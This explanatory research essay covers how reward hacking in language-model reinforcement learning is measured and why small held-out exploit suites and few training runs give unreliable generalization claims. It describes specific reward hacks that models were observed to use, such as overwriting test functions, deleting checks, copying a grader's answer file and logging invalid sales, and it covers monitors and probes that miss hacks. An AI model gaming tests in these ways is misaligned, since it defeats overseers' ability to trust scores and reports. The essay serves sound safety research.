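# Why small exploit suites make held-out overfitting severe in reward-hacking research

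## How training against reward hacking is tested on unseen exploits

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task as its designers intended. Language models learn to do this during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Each update then makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether the score came from honest work or from an exploit.

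A simple case comes from *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods for preventing reward hacking. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, was trained on programming problems, and each prompt mentioned in passing that a function named run_tests() would check the solution. If the model's answer contained its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one and could earn full marks by returning immediately or printing results without checking them. A researcher can create this flaw by accident by defining the tests in a set-up block that runs before the model's code. Nobody told the model about the flaw, and before training it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It found the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps. Afterwards, it hacked in about 79% of attempts on test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests.

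A rollout is one attempt by a model at one task. The hacking rate is the share of rollouts in which the model hacks, either in one environment or averaged over several. The programming task above is an exploit environment, a task with a known flaw, built so that researchers can detect when a model exploits it. An exploit type is a kind of flaw, such as tests that the model can overwrite, and hundreds of programming problems can share one. Exploit types need not involve code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) added a medical chat in which agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns partial credit, and a biography task in which invented facts raise the score for detail.

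Researchers usually detect reward hacks with a second, stricter score that is not used in training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as a hack when the tests that the model can alter pass but the original task is unsolved. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a larger testbed on the same principle, with a separate exploitable checker for each exploit type and one secure checker for comparison. The labels are imperfect because, as EleutherAI's researchers found, the two checkers also disagree when weak tests pass honest but buggy code.

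Anti-hacking training is any change to training meant to make a model hack less. Many versions rely on a monitor, a program or second model that reads rollouts and flags suspected hacks. A penalty lowers the reward of flagged rollouts, while screening drops them from the update. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the hack to the training prompts and removes it afterwards, in the hope that the model will associate hacking with the request. Penalties and screening can produce different results even with a monitor that makes no mistakes. In *Steering RL Training*, the penalty held hacking near zero, while screening let it gradually rise to 0.9%, apparently because correct solutions that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce the overwriting.

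*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* also includes the obvious remedy of fixing the environment, for instance by stopping the model from editing test cases. But developers can only fix flaws they know about. Much of the appeal of anti-hacking training is that it might also stop models from exploiting undiscovered flaws, though its effect on those is the hardest to test.

### Why some exploits stay out of training

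A method can eliminate the hack it targets while the model still hacks in other ways. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using an arithmetic game built by Khalifa and colleagues. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once, and it returns both its solution and the function that tests it. It can cheat by substituting a test that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or swapping in an easier problem. Ward and colleagues limited their monitor to detecting the always-passing test.

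Without any intervention, the model used the flagged hack in most rollouts. With a penalty on flagged rollouts, it never used that hack but deleted the number check in about 26% of rollouts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty made no qualitative difference. A researcher who could measure only the flagged hack might have concluded that the model had stopped reward hacking.

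However, the number-check hack still earned reward throughout that training, which gave the model a strong incentive to switch to it. The experiment shows what happens when training stops rewarding one exploit but still rewards similar ones, not whether the model would also avoid exploits it never encountered in training.

Khalifa and colleagues have more encouraging evidence. They penalized every form of tampering in the arithmetic game, then tested the model on two ordinary coding benchmarks, where it could hack in a different way, by writing the answers to visible test cases into the code. As the penalty in the game increased, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a LeetCode dataset, counting only solutions that passed the visible tests. The restraint carried over only partly, since the original model's rate on HumanEval was 3%. The breadth of the penalty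 may explain why these results differ from those of Ward and colleagues, but the two experiments also used different models and tests.

Other evidence suggests that transfer is partial and varies by model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a hack detector trained in one domain can help suppress hacking in others. EleutherAI instead trained models to hack, using 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 new ones. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new cases and Qwen 3 32B under 5%. Given this difference, there is little reason to assume that training against hacking generalizes equally well across model families.

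Researchers therefore keep a held-out suite, a set of exploit environments excluded from training, to test whether a method generalizes. The choice of what to hold out determines what the test can show. In *Steering RL Training*, the test problems were new to the model and the name of the checking function varied among ten alternatives, so a model that had only memorized "run_tests" would not have scored as a hacker. But every test problem had the same flaw as the training problems. The results can therefore show whether a lesson about overwriting tests applies to new problems, but not whether it applies to new kinds of flaw, which is normally what the claim that anti-hacking training generalizes means.

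### What a claim of generalization is about

Suppose a penalty cuts the hacking rate on a held-out suite from 60% to 10%. The narrowest conclusion is that this trained model seldom hacks on these exploits. A broader one is that the method produces models that seldom hack on these exploits, and the broadest is that it produces models that seldom hack on exploits in general. A researcher could cite the same 10% for all three, but each broader claim requires more evidence.

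Language researchers have long been concerned that a trained model may not represent the method that produced it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most published findings about BERT, a widely used language model, came from a small number of released copies. They trained 25 more, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, so that researchers could estimate what the procedure yields on average. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) likewise treats performance as an expectation over the whole learning pipeline, including its random choices.

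For reward hacking the average has to run over exploits as well. A training run is one complete training of a model; runs that differ only in their random seed are repeats of the same method. Let h(e, s) be the probability that the model from training run s hacks on exploit e. A generalization claim is then about

θ = the average of h(e, s) over exploits the researchers did not choose and over fresh training runs of the method.

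Researchers estimate θ from the exploit suite and training runs they have. Training runs are easy to sample at random, because anyone can draw a new seed. Exploits are harder to sample this way, because no list of all possible exploits exists, and the ones that matter most are those that future models will find in environments whose builders overlooked them. A suite contains only the exploits its builders could think of and detect. Treating it as a random sample is convenient, but if that assumption is wrong, the real uncertainty is larger than any formula will show.

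*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that the random selection of questions adds no uncertainty when somebody cares only about one specific set of questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its model still exploits one known hole in its own test system needs repeated attempts at that hole, but no new exploits.

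### The research loop

Researchers usually test a method more than once. A team might train a model with a penalty for hacking, run it on the held-out suite and find a hacking rate of 30%, with most of the hacks in one or two environments. After reading those rollouts, the team raises the penalty, rewrites the monitor's instructions or adds training tasks, then trains and tests again. Each version of the method, with its own settings, prompts, data or monitor, is a variant. Each further use of the same suite to judge a variant is a recheck.

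Published studies have chosen among versions of a method by comparing their results, usually for good reasons. Ward and colleagues tried several penalty sizes and several inoculation prompts as rivals to their own method, and reported the best-performing version of each, which favors the rivals. *Steering RL Training* used a language model as a monitor and chose its instructions by comparing several sets on one fixed dataset. The monitor recognized hacks with 67% accuracy on that dataset and about 50% during training. Reuse of the dataset is one possible reason for the drop, and another is that the behavior of the model being trained changed as training went on.

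No exploit from the suite enters the training data during the loop, so the suite is held out in that narrow sense. But after the first change, researchers use its scores to help design the next version and choose which version to keep. This makes the suite a tuning set, whatever the paper calls it. Machine-learning researchers normally keep a tuning set separate from the final test set for this reason, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated adaptive use "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself."

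A researcher who picks among five variants optimizes against the suite far less than a training algorithm that makes hundreds of updates against it. Rechecking once on a large suite with stable scores may cause almost no overfitting. The harm depends on how much each score varies by chance, because a variant that scores higher by chance is as likely to be selected as one that is better by the same amount.

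### Three levels of chance

A measured hacking rate depends on chance in three ways. First, a model samples its output at random, so it may hack on one attempt at a task and solve it honestly on the next. Second, a new training seed changes things such as the order of the training data, so one run may discover a hack that another never finds. Third, the rate is an average over the exploits in the suite, and an equally reasonable suite built around other flaws would have given a different average.

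Wang illustrates why repeating a test does not remove the chance involved in choosing its questions. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52, and both always give the same answers. The higher score is still weak evidence that the second model is better, because each count would typically move by about 5 with a fresh set of 100 questions. Similarly, repeated rollouts on the same exploits measure a model's behavior on those exploits more precisely but give no information about the exploits left out.

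Two recent evaluations from outside reward hacking show how misleading a single error bar can be. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, scores from three runs of one model with different seeds had a standard deviation of less than half a point on every task measured. Every run used the same test items, so this figure leaves out variation from the choice of items, and the benchmark's documentation advises against using it to compare models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test with 1,000 items implied an error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. That estimate accounted for the choice of items but not for differences between training runs, and retraining with the same recipe and a new seed produced variation roughly twice as large.

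A little algebra makes the point general. Take a suite of k exploit types, n training runs, and m rollouts for each combination of exploit and run. If exploits and runs contribute independently, the variance of the measured hacking rate is roughly

σ²(exploits)/k + σ²(runs)/n + σ²(rollouts)/(k × n × m).

Here each σ² is the variance in hacking at that level. A fuller version adds a term for exploits that only some runs discover. The number of rollouts, m, appears only in the last term. Suppose that hacking rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between exploits and 20 points between runs, and that rollouts have their largest possible variance, 0.25. With five exploits, three runs and 100 rollouts per combination of exploit and run, the standard error is 17.7 points. With 10,000 rollouts per combination, it is still 17.7 points. Increasing the runs from three to thirty reduces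 it only to 13.9 points, because there are still only five exploits.

Rollouts, training runs and exploit types also take different amounts of work to add, which affects what researchers collect. A basic training run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four high-end processors and generated some 51,000 rollouts. For evaluation, the researchers sampled ten answers per problem from each of three runs, all on a single exploit type. Generating another thousand rollouts takes very little compute compared with another run. Adding an exploit type requires someone to invent a flaw, build tasks around it and write a reliable detector, so researchers mostly add data at the level that takes the least work.

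## How few independent exploits a test suite contains

Published suites contain hundreds or thousands of attempts, but seldom more than a couple of dozen exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs with files and code, such as tracing a fault through service logs, and recorded shortcuts like reading the grader's answers. The jobs form four families of six steps each. In the main test, every step counts as a separate task, and each model attempted ten instances per family, for a total of 240 scored steps per model. Thaman also ran 35 chains per model, in which later steps need the output of earlier ones.

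In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, a sales agent short of its quota can reach it by logging an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can withhold the feedback link from angry customers, who would probably rate it badly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming-contest problems with three known hacks to test whether learning to hack would make the models misbehave in other ways.

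The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) takes programming problems from an existing benchmark and makes it easy for models to cheat, for instance by letting them write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files.

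Most of these researchers were not testing anti-hacking training, and only EleutherAI split its exploit types into training and held-out sets. But a researcher could use any of the collections as a held-out suite, and the table shows how much variety each would offer.

| Suite | Exploit types, settings or scenarios | Tasks or scored attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 4 task families | 240 scored steps per model, plus 35 chains |
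| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | 8 settings | 100 runs of one prompt in the sales setting; 80 different problems in the programming settings |
| EleutherAI | 26 exploit types, 13 for training and 13 held out | About 750 coding problems; 371 training examples |
| Golechha and colleagues | 3 hacks | Programming problems in 4 coding environments |
| Wong and colleagues | 3 environments with one flaw each | 102,400 training rollouts per run in coding and medical chat, 51,200 in biographies |
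| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios in 11 environments | 5 runs of each version of a scenario, per model |
| Gabor and colleagues | A few ways of cheating on tests | 154 problems |

Several suites have less variety than the middle column suggests. Two of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built share the same flaw, an incorrect test in a programming problem, and differ only in whether the problems are easy or hard. Golechha and colleagues released three coding environments besides the one they trained on, but all four contain the same three hacks.

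In the Gray Swan results, a few hacks can separate one model's score from another's. If every scenario had exactly five runs, each model would have 125, and a single cheating run would give a score of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, scored 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% would correspond to ten cheating runs. Faisal reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably had several versions or a different number of usable runs. Even so, the lowest score may come from only one or two cheating runs.

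EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, has the most clearly distinct exploit types because each type has its own checker. In the simplest, the model only has to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs that it passes to the model's code, so the code can change those inputs to a case with a known answer. Thirteen held-out types of this kind are many for this field, but still a small sample.

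### Why attempts in one environment are not independent

Two attempts in the same environment share a prompt, a flaw and any clues that reveal the flaw. One task in Thaman's log family asks the model to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed identifiers, and copied them in two calls. New instances of such a task contain new logs, but they offer the same exploit if the answer file stays in the same place. A model that habitually looks around the folder will probably find the file in most instances, and one that goes straight to the log will find it in few.

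Detection errors cluster for the same reason. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged and found three false alarms. In all three, the model had listed a folder without using what it found. A rule that wrongly flags a harmless behavior will do so wherever the environment encourages that behavior.

The attempts do not influence each other. They are correlated only because they share an environment, like tosses of the same biased coin.

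The sales setting in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* is the extreme case. For each result, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran a single prompt 100 times, with the same emails, quota and opportunities to log an invalid sale. Rewording an email or lowering the quota might change the hacking rate a lot, but the 100 runs don't measure that effect. The programming settings are better because 80 different problems average out the peculiarities of any single one. But every problem has the same kind of flaw, so the results still describe only one exploit type.

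### How much information correlated attempts contain

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, and their solution applies directly here. Suppose there are k environments with m attempts in each, and an attempt scores 1 if the model hacks and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between two attempts in the same environment. Assume for now that attempts in different environments are uncorrelated.

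The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. One environment contributes m variances of σ² each. It also contributes m(m−1) covariances of ρσ² each, because every attempt pairs with m−1 others. The total score in one environment therefore has variance

mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

Adding k such totals multiplies this by k, and dividing the sum by km to get the average hacking rate divides the variance by (km)². The result is

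variance of the average = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

If all km attempts were independent, the variance would be σ²/(km). The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is the penalty for correlation. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = km / [1 + (m−1)ρ].

For yes-or-no scores, ρ is the variance of the true hacking rates across environments, divided by p(1−p), where p is the average rate. If all environments have the same rate, ρ is 0 and every attempt counts as a separate observation. If the model always hacks in some environments and never in the others, ρ is 1 and each environment counts as a single observation, however many attempts it contains.

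Thaman's benchmark has four families with 60 scored steps each. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.3 = 18.7, so the 240 steps carry as much information as about 12.8 independent ones. Ten times as many steps in the same families would raise this only to 13.3, because the effective sample size approaches a limit of k/ρ, here 4/0.3, as the number of steps per family (m) grows. Spreading the original 240 steps over 24 families of ten would give an effective sample size of about 65.

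The value 0.3 is an illustration and is probably too high for these families. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that hacked most, had rates of 12.1%, 13.5%, 14.0% and 15.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With 60 steps per family, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 4.5 points even if the four true rates were identical. For ρ to be 0.3, the true rates would need a standard deviation of about 19 points. There is therefore no sign in these rates that this model's hacking depends on the family, and ρ may be close to zero.

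However, the published rates do not quite fit the published design. A single hack in 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, but DeepSeek-V3, a related model, has a rate of 0.4% in one family. A nonzero rate that low needs more than 200 attempts, so the averages must include more attempts than the 60 steps, or weight them in some way. Even with 250 attempts per family, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of R1-Zero's rates.

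A low ρ strengthens only claims about similar families. R1-Zero mostly used two kinds of hack, tampering with the evaluation and faking or skipping required earlier work. If all four families allow the same shortcuts, they should produce similar rates, and a fifth family with those shortcuts probably would too. That similarity is little evidence about a family with a different kind of shortcut. ρ depends on how a researcher groups the attempts, and the grouping has to match the claim. For a claim about unseen exploits, the groups should be exploit types.

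Other groupings of the same data might well show larger differences. In all four families of Thaman's chains, hacking rose sharply when the chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model cannot see, so the model can no longer verify its own work. Thaman attributes the rise to this change. If that is right, the type of check matters more than the subject of the task, and calculating ρ by family would not show its effect.

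Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when each group contains many attempts. With ρ = 0.05, four families of 60 steps provide about as much information as 61 independent steps, a quarter of the nominal 240. Wong and colleagues' environments each generate tens of thousands of rollouts per run, and at that scale the effective number depends almost entirely on k and ρ.

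### How far hacking rates differ between environments

Evidence from other suites suggests that large correlations are common. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

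A researcher would have concluded that o3 almost never hacks from HCAST alone, or that it always hacks from that single RE-Bench task alone. Treating each collection as one large environment and weighting the two equally gives a ρ of about 0.17. The true ρ for individual tasks is probably higher, since tasks within RE-Bench also differed.

METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model on them with different supporting software.

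Part of the gap may come from how METR looked for hacks. For RE-Bench, its researchers inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task families where they had found hacking. That method does not work on HCAST because many of its tasks are scored only pass or fail, so they used another model as a monitor to flag suspicious runs and reviewed those by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, both found the same two hacks, the monitor found two more, and the high-score method found one more. Missing that many hacks could change the ratio, though it could hardly explain a 43-fold difference by itself.

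In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' suite, the ranking of environments by hacking rate also differs between models. On average, rates were highest in the easy programming problems, the sales setting and a multiple-choice test that reveals which wrong answer will score well. In the sales setting, the Claude models hacked less when given more room to reason, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more.

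The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. On average, the hacking rate rose relative to the earlier model by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones. The effect of training would have looked much larger in a suite with only coding tasks than in one with only conversations and sales. The researchers point out that much of the reinforcement learning for these models used coding environments, so the coding settings may be closer to the models' training tasks.

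### Countermeasures that work in one environment and fail in another

Comparing two versions of a model on the same environments removes some of this variation. If one environment always produces more hacking than another, that difference cancels when a researcher subtracts each environment's hacking rate after the intervention from its rate before. The effect of the intervention still varies between environments, and that variation can also be large.

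Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor in their medical chat and biography environments. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and a judge is a second language model that reads its answers. The researchers improved both by flagging more answers and replacing some hard training problems with easier ones. They also switched the probe from penalties to screening, and used a more capable model as the judge. The resulting changes in hacking, compared with training without a monitor, were:

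| Environment | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | −22.4 points | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | −9 points | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, the two monitors look equally good. There were only about 23 points of extra hacking to remove, and both monitors brought hacking down to about the rate of a model trained without the flaw. In biographies, the judge again removed essentially all the extra hacking, while the probe removed about a tenth of it. The probe had recognized 68% of the hacks in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the biography model learned to hack. Easier problems and screening helped the probe in medical chat but slightly hurt it in biographies.

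A researcher who had tested only medical chat would have had no reason to prefer the judge. The judge's average reduction across the two environments is 54.7 points. Even if Wong and colleagues measured each effect perfectly, the difference between the environments would give that average a standard error of 31.5 points.

The effect of telling models not to hack also varies by setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to avoid the specific exploit in each setting, for example not to write test answers into the code. This nearly ended hacking in the sales setting but made only a modest difference in the programming settings. They also let models opt out of impossible tasks. When models could skip a task whose description was missing, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Giving models a command to give up in the programming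 settings was less effective.

METR found that instructions had even less effect on one task from RE-Bench. It added four instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to hack in most runs. These instructions were more general than those of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference in results. But general instructions are the relevant test for unseen exploits, because nobody can write a prompt that names a flaw they haven't discovered.

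### How different exploits can become one

The calculation so far assumes that results in different environments are independent. They may not be, even when a builder has taken care to make each flaw different. Suppose a suite has 20 programming environments whose tests the model cannot overwrite or satisfy with memorized answers. The builder expects the model to find a separate weakness in each. But all 20 start their tests through the same command-line program and count the tests as passed if it returns an exit code of 0, which usually means that a program finished without an error. A model that can replace this program with one that always returns 0 will pass every test in all 20 environments without reading any of the problems.

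Whether a training run finds that trick now moves all 20 results together. A variant that never finds it will appear to have resisted 20 exploits, although it has only missed one. The formula can include this by adding a correlation r between attempts in different environments. Each attempt then has m(k−1) partners outside its own environment, and the effective sample size becomes

km / [1 + (m−1)ρ + m(k−1)r].

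With 20 environments, 60 attempts in each and ρ = 0.3, the 1,200 attempts are equivalent to about 64 independent ones if r is 0, but only about nine if r is 0.1. In the second case the limit is 1/r, so adding more environments with the same shared weakness could not raise the figure above ten.

Labeling each environment only as hacked or not hacked can hide the overlap. A detector that checks only whether the final result was legitimate will correctly report a hack in all 20 environments, so a table of results by environment will seem to show 20 separate exploits. To count the distinct exploits, a researcher can fix one weakness and run the suite again. If hacking disappears in every environment, they all shared that weakness.

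Thaman's tests of defenses give a rough example of how exploits overlap. Without defenses, the average hacking rate across models was 6.5%. Used separately, restricted file access lowered it by 2.4 points, randomized intermediate outputs by 1.3, stricter grading boundaries by 2.7 and step-by-step verification by 2.1. These reductions add up to 8.5 points, which is more than the original rate, while the four defenses together removed 5.7. Thaman emphasizes that the combination worked better than any single defense, which shows that the defenses do not all block the same hacks. But the sum implies that they overlap considerably, since more than one defense could prevent some of the hacks. The benchmark's six exploit categories are therefore unlikely to be six independent weaknesses.

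The number of independent exploits also depends on what the model can do. A weak model may never think of replacing the test program, so the 20 environments count as separate exploits for it but as one for a stronger model. If a model cannot find an exploit, its hacking rate on that exploit is zero with or without anti-hacking training, so the rate cannot be used to judge whether the training worked. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on other exploits and explicitly asked them to look for hacks, but each found only about 35% of the held-out ones. If that share applied evenly to exploit types, a suite of 13 types would contain only four or five that these models could find.

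Builders can add environments more easily by planting detectable hacks in existing tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a benchmark of terminal and coding work. This can quickly increase the number of tasks, but the effective sample grows with it only if the new tasks require hacks that the model can find and has not already learned elsewhere in the suite.

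## How much hacking varies between identical training runs

Even a suite with many independent exploits measures only the models researchers test on it. If they retrain the same model with a new random seed, its hacking rate can go from almost zero to more than half. Most of this variation comes from how hacking starts.

### How a hack breaks out

Most of the training runs described below used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each problem several times. It then makes the attempts that scored above their average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A hack that the model never tries has no effect on training, even if it would have scored well.

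In *Steering RL Training*, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of attempts before training, and each training step used 256 attempts. At that rate, the model tries to overwrite the tests about once every four steps, and about 99% of runs should include at least one such try in the first 20 steps. But some of these tries fail and earn no extra reward, and a single success changes the model only slightly.

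How much it changes the model depends on the rest of the group. With yes-or-no scores and a group in which a share p of attempts succeed, the usual form of GRPO gives each success a weight of

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p).

A hack that is the only success among 16 attempts has a weight of 3.9. If eight of the other attempts solve the problem honestly, its weight is 0.9. An early hack on a very hard problem therefore counts several times as much as one on an easier problem, and it is a matter of chance which problems the early hacks occur on.

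A monitor that makes random mistakes adds more variation between identical runs. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, valid code earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3. A penalty of 3 leaves a flagged hack with 0.5, the same as valid code that fails the tests, but a hack that the monitor misses keeps the full 3.5. If the monitor randomly misses one hack in ten, at least one of the first ten hacks has a 65% chance of getting through.

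Each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely, so hacking spreads faster once it begins. The simplest demonstration is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect. The researchers asked a small Llama model for short pieces of writing and secretly added reward whenever a chosen word appeared. The word stayed rare at first, then spread to about half of all responses over roughly 20 steps, and soon appeared in nearly all of them. The training signal was strongest near the halfway point because GRPO learns by comparing responses within a group, and it can't learn to favor the word when all of them or none of them contain it.

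When the task was a story about an ancient forest, rarer words generally took longer to spread:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The lowest three shares correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so they are rough estimates. Prime Intellect also reports only one timing per word, and a second seed might have changed the order of neighboring rows.

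A hack spreads more slowly when honest progress also earns reward. In another of the company's experiments, the model had to follow several writing rules. When it earned the ordinary reward only by passing every rule at once, which it almost never managed, the hidden word reached half of responses by step 38. When the reward was the average over seven rules, so that partial improvement earned some reward, this took 77 steps.

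Some models never find the exploit unaided. In the arithmetic game built by Khalifa and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but a 7-billion-parameter version did so only after supervised training. The larger model's hacking rate then peaked at about 96%, compared with about 60% for the smaller one.

This process explains why final hacking rates tend to be either very low or very high. If the steep climb lasts 20 steps and training lasts 200, few runs will end during the climb. Two runs that differ only in when the climb starts can end at opposite extremes.

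### How far apart breakouts begin

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs of two small Qwen models on programming problems, nearly all with the same test-overwriting flaw. They wanted to predict the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. For comparison, they randomly split ten runs of one recipe into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other.

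The prediction was off by an average of 23.5% across eight recipes. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had zero error, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and all received the final step as their onset. The other seven had an average error of 27%, and the worst had an error of 45%. So even five runs give only a rough idea of when a method's hacking typically starts.

Each recipe in these comparisons fixed the order of the training problems, so repeated runs differed only in other random choices, such as which answers the model sampled. Deng and colleagues chose four orderings to delay hacking, and these pushed its onset back by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler ones. A seed that also shuffles the training data, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, therefore adds another source of variation between runs.

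Their results also don't fully fit the pattern in Prime Intellect's table. A model that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach the threshold than one that hacked less, so researchers cannot predict the risk of a breakout from the starting rate alone.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar spread for misaligned behavior that emerges during reinforcement learning. Across runs of the same model with different seeds, the behavior began several hundred steps apart, and in some runs it never appeared within the fixed training time. The paper's main graph averages over the seeds, so the spread is visible only in a separate graph of the individual runs.

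### What three runs per method showed

*Steering RL Training* used three runs per method and tested each trained model on 113 problems. In most runs with a monitor, either training eliminated hacking or the hacking rate rose to between 40% and 60%.

With so few runs, a single breakout can decide a comparison. A penalty based on a probe with 80% accuracy produced no hacking in three runs. A penalty based on a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy produced an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of its three runs broke out. The researchers suggested that the probe might detect precursors of hacking, which would explain how a less accurate monitor could do better. But if both methods had the same one-in-six chance of a breakout per run, there would still be a 40% chance that exactly one of the six runs broke out, making one method look worse.

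The study's broader finding that penalties prevent hacking better than screening is also uncertain. Each method was tested with five monitors and three runs per monitor, and hacking exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a p-value of 0.33. The researchers' explanation, that screening removes hacks from training without discouraging them, is plausible, but these counts add little support for it.

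Results with inoculation prompting varied even more. In some runs, the model seldom hacked once the researchers removed the prompt, while in others it had learned the hack almost completely. In one run, the model never took up hacking during training, so a low hacking rate from such a run would not be evidence that inoculation worked.

The researchers tested for statistical significance, but their test left out the variation between training runs. For each problem, they averaged 30 scores, ten from each of the three trained models, and used a paired t-test to compare these averages with those of models trained without the flaw. Because the units in this test are problems, it can show that these three models hack more than the other three across similar problems, but not that new models trained the same way would also hack more.

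The strength of the evidence from the simulated monitor's 15% average depends on whether each problem or each run counts as one observation. If the gap from the baseline has a standard deviation of 20 points between problems, then with 113 problems the standard error is 1.9 points and the t-statistic is about 8, which is very strong evidence of a difference. That calculation is correct, but it doesn't test the method. Testing the method requires counting each run as one observation. The method's three runs had hacking rates of 45%, 0% and 0%, and all three baseline runs had 0%, so the standard error is 15 points and the t-statistic is exactly 1, which is almost no evidence.

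The researchers warned that "looking at only a single run would often have led to incorrect conclusions." The abstract of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later version of the work with two environments, also cites variability across training runs as a challenge.

### What changed with ten runs

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study is a follow-up by the same three researchers. It kept the model, the 992 training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per step, but changed several other things:

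| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method | 3 | 10 |
| Length of training in the coding environment | 200 steps | 400 steps |
| Coding test problems | 113 | 238 |
| Main measure of hacking | Average hacking rate after training | Share of runs that hack |
| Data for the main probe | Hacks from the same coding problems | Deceptive responses from unrelated tasks |
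| Main judge model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |

The follow-up also counts a run as hacked if its correct answers collapse, and such thresholds can change the result. Because of these differences, the extra runs may not be the cause of any change in results between the two studies.

Screening with perfect labels gives the most direct comparison, since it uses neither the probe nor the judge. In the first study, the average hacking rate with this screening was 0.9% across three runs. None of those runs had a serious breakout, because a single run at 20% would have raised the average to at least 6.7%. In the follow-up, hacking broke out in four of ten runs. Some of those breakouts may have come after step 200, where the first study stopped. Even with identical set-ups, the two results would be compatible, because a method with a 40% chance of a breakout in each run would have none in three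 runs 22% of the time.

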